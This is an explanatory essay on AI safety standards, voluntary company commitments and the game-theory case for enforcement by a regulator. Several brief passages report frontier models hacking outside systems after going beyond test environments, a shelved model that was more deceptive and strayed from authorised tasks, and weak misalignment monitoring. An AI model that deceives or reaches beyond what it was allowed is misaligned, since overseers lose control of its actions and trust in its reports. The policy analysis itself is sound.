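# Regulator-backed AI safety standards and the difficulty of getting many developers to adopt one set

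## What a safety standard is and how a regulator can back one

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how safe their systems have to be. Each company writes its own rules for testing new models, chooses which dangers to look for, and publishes some of this as a promise, which it can usually change or drop without breaking any law. One proposal is to replace these separate promises with a single agreed set of safety standards, backed by a public regulator.

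Such standards would deal mainly with robustness, reliability and explainability. Robustness is how well a system keeps working correctly when its inputs or conditions change, including when someone attacks it. Reliability is how consistently it does what its users require under stated conditions, over a stated time or number of uses. Explainability is how well the reasons for its output can be put in a form that a particular person can understand and use.

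Some AI companies now ask for binding rules. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), Microsoft calls on governments to set safety and robustness standards and to test the most advanced models before release. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the government early access to new models, news of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about a risk.

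The proposal needs developers to agree on a standard and a regulator to back it, and either can happen without the other. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to a press report summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). That would be an agreement among three companies without a regulator's backing. A regulator could also back a standard that most developers dislike.

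### What counts as a standard

National standards bodies such as Croatia's HZN define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. European Union law adds that compliance "is not compulsory" (EUR-Lex, 2024). In the United States, the White House budget office tells federal agencies to count definitions, test methods, product rules and management practices as standards, but not codes of ethics or professional rules of personal conduct (OMB, 2016).

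An AI safety standard is a written, shared specification of what a developer must do, measure or achieve, precise enough for someone else to check. It is not binding by itself. It becomes regulator-backed when a public authority requires, rewards or enforces it, no matter who wrote it.

A principle is much looser than a standard. On 4 December 2026, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced a set of principles that grew out of a meeting King Charles had convened with leading figures in AI. The principles are meant to ensure that AI serves human dignity and benefits societies. Few people would object to that goal, but an inspector could not use it to pass or fail a model.

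A company commitment can be far more exact than a principle. The most detailed ones come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws identify these developers by thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training. Many of them publish a frontier safety framework, a document that names the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company also keeps a separate public document that applies parts of the framework to its regulatory obligations, such as reporting on models and responding to incidents. A framework of this sort may have almost everything a standard needs, but only one developer has committed to it, and that developer can edit the text and judges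 its own compliance.

People also confuse benchmarks with standards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It doesn't determine what score is good enough or what a developer must do after a bad one. A standard can set both, and can name a benchmark as the way to measure.

Laws tend to use general words such as "robust" or "transparent" without saying how anyone would check for these qualities. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes standards as providing the procedures and technical tools to put those words into practice. It also notes that when a government writes its own standard and makes it binding, there is little difference between the standard and regulation.

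### Four kinds of standard

The term "AI standards" covers documents that serve very different purposes, so two companies can both follow AI standards and have almost nothing in common. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* uses a classification by Florian Ostmann and Christopher Thomas that sorts standards by purpose. Four kinds matter for safety, leaving aside the standards that let devices and networks connect.

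Terminology standards define what words mean. Without them, two developers could each report that a model is "robust" and mean different things. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) records that the main international committee on AI has published definitions of key concepts.

Measurement standards specify how to assess something. The same committee has issued documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the layered mathematical structures inside most modern AI. Such a document can make two companies' results comparable without requiring either result to be good. Governments are preparing more such material. In July 2026 a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open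 questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduced this guidance, which is not yet a standard, though standards are usually developed from guidance of this kind.

Management standards concern the organisation more than the product. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out how a company should govern its use of AI. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, but the Ada Lovelace Institute observes that it points to no specific evaluations. A company could follow every step carefully and still release a dangerous model.

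Performance thresholds state a result that a system has to reach. For AI, a threshold could be a maximum score on a test of whether a model helps an untrained person make a weapon, with no release above that score. People who call for safety standards usually have performance thresholds in mind, but these are the least common kind of standard. When the European standards bodies began work on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, they planned to include only "example metrics". Engineers know what to measure in children's car seats, so the US federal standard for those seats can be more exact. It runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes.

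The scarcity of these standards matters because many regulators prefer them. OMB tells US agencies to favour standards that state the required result and let the company choose the method, since this allows the most flexibility. An AI rule about results first needs an agreed way to measure them, so a regulator in a hurry may have to settle for rules about process.

### Who writes standards, and how

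Most standards come from private bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national standards organisations or national committees as members, and have worked together on AI since 2017 through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, also write harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to give detail to a law. NIST is a government agency, but it does not regulate AI companies, and they may ignore its framework. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards, sometimes faster than ISO and IEC and sometimes in competition with them. The remaining bodies are industry groups. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds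 to make and enforce rules for its own members.

At ISO, agreement on a new standard starts with a proposal from a member. The national bodies taking part in the relevant committee vote on the proposal over three months. If a majority approves and at least five bodies offer experts, a working group starts to draft. Its members act as independent experts rather than national delegates, and they rewrite the text until they agree. The draft then goes to the full committee, where national bodies comment on it, sometimes over several rounds.

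The draft then goes to a wider vote, also lasting three months, in which every national member of ISO may take part. To pass, it needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. If 30 countries take part in the committee and 60 vote in all, the draft needs 20 of the 30 and fails if 16 or more of the 60 vote against it. A final two-month vote under the same rules comes before publication. The three ballots take eight months in total, not counting the drafting, which is most of the work.

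OMB defines consensus as general agreement, not unanimity, reached through an open and balanced process that considers objections fairly and allows appeals. A standard can therefore be published over a large developer's objections. Developers have no vote at ISO anyway, and take part through the experts they lend and the national bodies they belong to. Once a standard is published, each company can still choose whether to follow it, unless someone requires it to.

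The procedure has drawbacks. Committees usually revise a standard only every five years, a long time in AI, though they may start sooner. ISO and IEC pay for their work partly by selling the finished documents, often for hundreds of pounds each. Most people with the right knowledge work for the companies that the standard will bind.

### From endorsement to licence

No one is obliged to follow a newly published standard. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe how standards usually make their way into regulation in the United States. Safety experts in industry come to agree on a good practice, a standards body turns it into a precise text, and lawmakers then refer to that text when they regulate. Lawmakers separately choose how strongly to back the standard, with options ranging from a statement of support to a veto.

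The requirement "test the model before release" is too vague to serve as a standard because it doesn't specify which version of the model to test, which tests to run, or what to do after a bad result. A standards body might instead require a developer to run a named set of tests on the final version, use testers from outside the team that trained it, keep a written report, and hold back any model that scores above a fixed limit for giving dangerous help.

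The lightest form of backing is endorsement, in which a public body calls the standard good practice and does nothing more. Britain's AI Security Institute works at about this level. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out practices that could later feed into formal standards, and states that it does not aim to mandate them. A developer that skips the standard's tests may have to answer awkward questions from customers or the press, but faces no other consequence.

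Under a purchasing condition, the government buys only models that have passed an assessment against the standard, and a developer that wants the contract must produce its report. US agencies must already prefer standards from consensus bodies to government-only ones when buying, unless that would be illegal or impractical. The condition puts pressure only on companies that want to sell to the state, so a developer that earns its money from consumer subscriptions, or gives its model away, can carry on as before.

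A safe harbour gives full or partial legal protection to developers that follow a named standard. Testing remains optional, but a developer that tested can use its report to claim the protection if someone sues after an accident, while one that did not must defend its conduct without it. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that even without a special law, courts may treat a standard as evidence of what counts as reasonable behaviour. If the tests are too easy, developers can gain protection without taking enough care, leaving injured people to bear the losses.

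A presumption of conformity depends on a legal duty. Suppose a law requires developers to reduce serious risks before release but does not specify how. A developer that follows the harmonised testing standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty unless the regulator shows otherwise. A developer may lawfully use another method, but must then persuade the regulator that it works. Most companies would probably choose the standard, so it can become the normal way to comply even though it remains legally voluntary.

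A legal mandate requires developers to meet the testing standard. Lawmakers write the standard into a regulation or refer to it there, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A developer that skips the tests commits an offence, even if it has other good evidence that its model is safe. The regulator can investigate and punish, though normally only after the model is released. Mandates also become outdated when the standard they refer to is revised. The US workplace safety agency, for example, often refers to private standards in its rules and has to amend the rules when new versions come out.

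Under a licence, the developer sends the report to the regulator and may not release the model until the regulator approves it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine before approval. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a delayed decision blocks release just as a refusal would. Microsoft's call for compulsory government testing comes close to this, but a power to test models does not include a power to block their release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the lack of each power as a separate gap in British law. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* likens shared standards among the leading developers to building codes and fire standards. Those codes save lives partly because inspectors in many places have a comparable power to keep people out of an unsafe building.

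This order reflects how much freedom the developer keeps, not how much its behaviour changes. A condition set by a very large buyer may change a company's behaviour more than a mandate that nobody inspects. The strength of any backing also depends heavily on conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a company or system meets the standard. This can range from the company's own signed declaration to testing and certification by outsiders. A regulator can attach either to almost any form of backing, so a licence is weaker than it looks if it rests on the developer's own unverified report.

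Stronger backing also does little to improve what the standard contains. Peter Cihon, who wrote an early report on AI standards, argued in reply to O'Keefe and colleagues that standards spread good practice from the leaders to other developers but have difficulty influencing the leaders. If the testing standard records what the most careful developer already does, a mandate will require nothing new of that developer at first, but it will stop the company from testing less later, when a rival is about to release first.

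## What companies have promised on their own and what they kept

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made several rounds of joint safety promises, usually with a government or a public figure as host, and many have also written their own rules. Their record of keeping these commitments is the most direct evidence on whether a regulator is needed, because a mandate would add little beyond administrative work if companies reliably kept them.

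### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House about generative AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find faults (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about dangers with governments and one another. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the trained numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and to reward outsiders who reported security holes. The other four commitments were to label AI-made content, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

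A company that broke its promises faced no penalty, and nobody had the job of checking. The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised almost nothing. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, using its own wording. They split the promise on model weights, for example, into three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits which staff can access the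 weights. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a 1 on each question where they found enough evidence and a 0 where they did not.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, and the other five averaged a little over half. Some of the zeros matter less because several signatories mostly do not develop models and have few weights to steal. But Meta and Nvidia, which do train models, also scored zero.

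The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Forum membership may have helped, but the same six companies were also among the seven that signed first, and they probably had more money and staff to do safety work and write about it than a firm like Stability AI. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much each of these factors contributed.

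The scores also measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without saying so publicly. It may have good reason not to describe how it protects model weights, since the details would help a thief. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. A company could also earn a 1 by describing a badly run programme well, because Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents and left out press reports and leaks.

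The scores also cannot show that the promise changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 to test it before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do this kind of testing. But the study did find that almost a year and a half after the first companies signed, there was no public confirmation of about half of what the group had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, be tailored to the type of company, and require public reporting, perhaps after six months.

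### Seoul and the frameworks that followed

Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Mistral from France. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. There was again no penalty for breaking these promises.

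Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a promise that nobody enforced. Not all of them were on time, as Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and finished it in August 2025.

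Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or named a capability level at which they would pause development, although thresholds were central to their commitments in Seoul.

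These percentages can't be compared directly with the White House scores. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had done what they said, while Stelling and colleagues judged how good the plans were. A company could fully follow a framework that scored 20% and still manage the risk badly.

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, some weeks before it published a full account of the safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments, as *Time* reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google maintained that it was honouring the commitments. The dispute went unresolved because the Seoul signatories had set up no body to decide who was right.

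### How companies rewrite their own frameworks

The most closely watched frameworks have changed in substance. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under that policy, each new level of dangerous capability would require matching safeguards, and Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its share of the total risk would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Before doing so, OpenAI is to confirm that the risks have actually changed,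 announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Suppose two developers both require a certain safeguard before they release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and both have a clause of this sort. If a third developer releases such a model without the safeguard, either of the first two may drop it as well, as long as it judges that its own conditions are met. The least careful company has then influenced the rules of the other two, which is one way competition weakens promises. OpenAI's conditions make this harder, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

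Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the commitment to hold back training unless the company could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

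The change has some merit, because a company that would abandon a rule under pressure does better to admit it beforehand, and the risk reports give outsiders more to examine. But nobody who had relied on the 2023 promise could hold Anthropic to it, including customers, employees and any legislator who had decided that a law could wait.

### When a company keeps its own rule

Companies sometimes hold back a model that doesn't meet their own standards. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping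 to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

This is evidence in favour of company commitments, because an internal rule stopped a flagship product when no law required it. It is harder to know how often such rules work, because outsiders hear about a model that a company holds back only if the company or a leaker tells them, and they cannot see when someone has quietly moved the pass mark.

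That same week, however, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, company emails cited by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. Both stories may well be true, because a company can follow its rules in one department and break them in another, and outsiders learn which only afterwards.

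Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

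Anthropic's conclusion held up even though much of the support for it failed, and limited capability becomes less reassuring with every new model. METR also learned of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A researcher scoring Anthropic on its published documents, as Wang and colleagues did, would have missed this.

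### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new set of promises at the White House. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not only for machines cleverer than people. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

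The signing followed a run of security incidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models went beyond a test environment and reached outside systems. The four points of the Joint Commitment, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail, apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
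2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large companies already organise their financial controls in much this way, and the design is sensible. It is broadly a management standard and contains no performance threshold.

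The text fills one page, apart from the signatures, and doesn't define its most important words. An auditor might count as "independent" even if it earned most of its income from the company it was checking. "Working" could mean that the controls exist, that staff follow them, or that they would catch a dangerous model. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that the pact also names no auditors.

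People in the auditing business noticed the gap at once. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the security and AI assessment firm Schellman, called it a giant loophole that nobody audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argued that rules for auditors would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in the issue, but their concern is reasonable. A company free to choose any auditor can choose a lenient one, and the pact gives it no reason to pay more for a stricter examination.

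Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding". According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. It creates no new regulatory requirements either, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and three of them now plan the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

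The signatories and their allies disagreed about how much the pact had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu reads this as treating the job as done. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called the pact only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, welcomed it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but found other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

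The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

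The Joint Commitment is easier to check than the promises of 2023 because it sets dates, including a New Year deadline for hiring an auditor. But the deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The standards are also internal to each company, so the six companies may end up with different minimums. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

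LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, whereas Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. Stan's description fits better, because LaCasse also acknowledges that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines. The administration could use its purchases of AI systems and its export controls to apply pressure, but it has not tied either to these promises.

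### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the White House published its deadlines, the Ditchley Foundation released the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on them with people from government, universities and charities. Ditchley developed the text in confidential talks. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories.

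Under the ten principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, people should stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. Others concern caution with frontier AI, the environment, fulfilling work and access to education. Ditchley intends them as values for companies and governments to judge their choices by, not as a system of regulation. They set no deadlines or penalties and name few actions that a researcher could score the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments.

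## The case for one enforced standard over separate promises

Companies have kept some of their safety promises and softened or dropped others, but that record does not show that a regulator would do better. The argument for replacing separate promises with one enforced standard has four premises:

1. Competition rewards a developer for cutting safety work.
2. A promise that the developer can withdraw does not remove that reward.
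3. A common standard makes the conduct of different developers comparable and checkable.
4. A regulator can make a breach cost more than it gains.

The argument needs all four. If competition already rewarded care, for example, companies would need neither promises nor a regulator.

### What competition rewards

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition can push AI developers to test less. Careful development takes money and time, because a company has to test more and sometimes delay or abandon a product. Delay hurts most when the first company to market wins customers who are reluctant to switch, or secures scarce hardware and researchers. If one developer speeds up by cutting its testing, its rivals can catch up by cutting theirs. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their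 systems are riskier.

Drug companies also value speed, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and a bad accident can ruin a company's name. Being first may not be worth much, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can even favour safety. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He is defending his own company's strategy, and he accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is also very real.

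Askell and colleagues think the drug industry behaves better largely because regulation, liability and market forces together make companies pay for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers can't judge aviation software, and even developers find failures hard to predict. Many of the people harmed will never have bought the product. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company owns, and the threat of damages gives the company no added reason to prevent losses beyond that amount.

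Some people working for competing AI developers seem to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their request suggests they doubted that their employers could slow down without help.

### A game with two developers

How well a promise holds up under this pressure depends on what a company gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers each choose between taking care and cutting corners. We can score the outcomes with invented numbers that stand for everything a company values, including profit, reputation and not hurting people. If both take care, each gets 3. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both cut corners, each gets 2.

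| One developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival takes care | Its payoff if the rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 3 | 1 |
| Cut corners | 4 | 2 |
| Cut corners, with a penalty of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cut corners, with the temptation lowered to 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

With no penalty, a developer gets one more point by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival also cuts corners. Both therefore cut corners and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Promises do not help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise can expect 4 points for breaking its own and only 3 for keeping it.

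If a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 for cutting corners, a developer that cuts corners gets 2 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while a careful developer still gets 3 and 1. Care is better in both cases, so neither developer has to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. If the penalty works, neither developer incurs it and both end up with 3 instead of 2, which is why a company might sincerely ask for a law that binds it.

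The result changes if the penalty disappears but the temptation falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers pay less for unsafe systems. A developer that expects its rival to be careful now prefers care, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. One that expects its rival to cut corners still prefers to cut corners, because it gets 2 instead of 1. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. Once both developers are careful, or both are careless, neither has a reason to change on its own. Mutual assurance may be enough to get both to choose care.

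Askell and colleagues give a rule for how much assurance a developer needs. Let p be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will take care. The expected value of taking care is then 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. In the Stag Hunt, the expected value of cutting corners is 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, so taking care is better when p is above two-thirds. In the original game, the expected value of cutting corners is 2 + 2p, which is always one point higher than that of taking care, so no amount of trust makes taking care the better choice.

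Any measure that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma also solves the Stag Hunt, but the reverse is not true. A penalty of 0.5 would change nobody's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt each developer would need to be only one-third confident that the other will cooperate, down from two-thirds.

The Stag Hunt is a serious problem for the second premise, because in that game a promise can work if the rival believes it. Repetition also helps, since a company that cuts corners today may lose its rivals' cooperation tomorrow, and this can make a Prisoner's Dilemma behave more like a Stag Hunt. Developers do sometimes act as if they were in one. The clauses that tie Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards to their rivals' conduct are what one would expect from companies willing to be careful only if others are. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI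 and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

But a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would say the same things, because it gains when its rivals slow down. A promise raises p only if rivals can see that the company keeps it. Payoffs can also change. Askell and colleagues expect close competition to increase the gain from defecting, so an understanding that holds while one company is far ahead may collapse when others catch up. Nobody knows whether the real temptation is closer to 4 or to 2.5. A large enough penalty works in either case, which is a good argument for having one.

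The model leaves out a lot. Real companies choose how much care to take, and may neglect safety without realising it. There are also more than two companies, which usually makes cooperation harder. The table includes no payoff for the public, so two developers could both be satisfied with a level of care that is too low for everyone else.

### Comparing developers and punishing a breach

A penalty for cutting corners requires an agreed definition of cutting corners. When each company writes its own safety framework, two developers can both keep their promises yet run quite different tests. A common standard lets an outsider ask them all the same questions. It also lets each developer see what its rivals are doing, which would help even without a penalty in a Stag Hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do.

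A common standard can also hide differences between companies. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). When companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, outsiders can learn from the differences which ones are serious. Once they have all signed the same code, they look alike. A careless company that has an accident can then point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

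The smoke screen works only while outsiders cannot measure what members do. Almost every developer will pass a standard that requires a written policy and a responsible manager, but one that requires independently checked results on a shared test will separate good developers from bad ones. The third premise is therefore much stronger for standards about results than for standards about paperwork, and AI has few standards about results.

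Enforcement is also difficult because real penalties, unlike the one in the game, are uncertain. If a regulator catches half of the developers that cut corners, a fine of 2 costs them 1 on average, which only cancels their gain of 1. If it catches a quarter, the fine has to be more than 4 to outweigh the gain.

Regulators may also know too little to write good rules. Amodei takes this worry seriously in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and associates it with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that officials who lack the necessary information can easily produce rules that are both burdensome and ineffective. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can generally relocate, so countries may compete to offer the lightest rules.

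A regulator may not fix a problem even after identifying it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still to be made across at least 62 US nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had listed some of these issues as resolved as early as 1978.

A regulator does not have to do all the technical work itself. Amodei suggests that private evaluators could test models under government authorisation and inspection. Licensing also depends less on catching offenders afterwards. Another drawback of leaving punishment to the industry is that competition law often limits how far rival companies may penalise one another for breaking a joint agreement. But a regulator that doesn't use its powers would still be ineffective, as the nuclear case shows.

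### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Supporters of enforcement often claim that self-regulation fails, and the US chemical industry is an unusually good test of this. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

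The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes called for companies to reduce waste, for instance, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

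King and Lenox tested the programme against official pollution data from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members.

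The second finding needs some caution. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this version of the test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. The study did not measure accidents or worker safety, where the programme might have done more good. Still, it found no sign that members improved faster.

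The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and non-members' reductions sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already identified collective action problems in the programme. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

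### INPO in the nuclear industry

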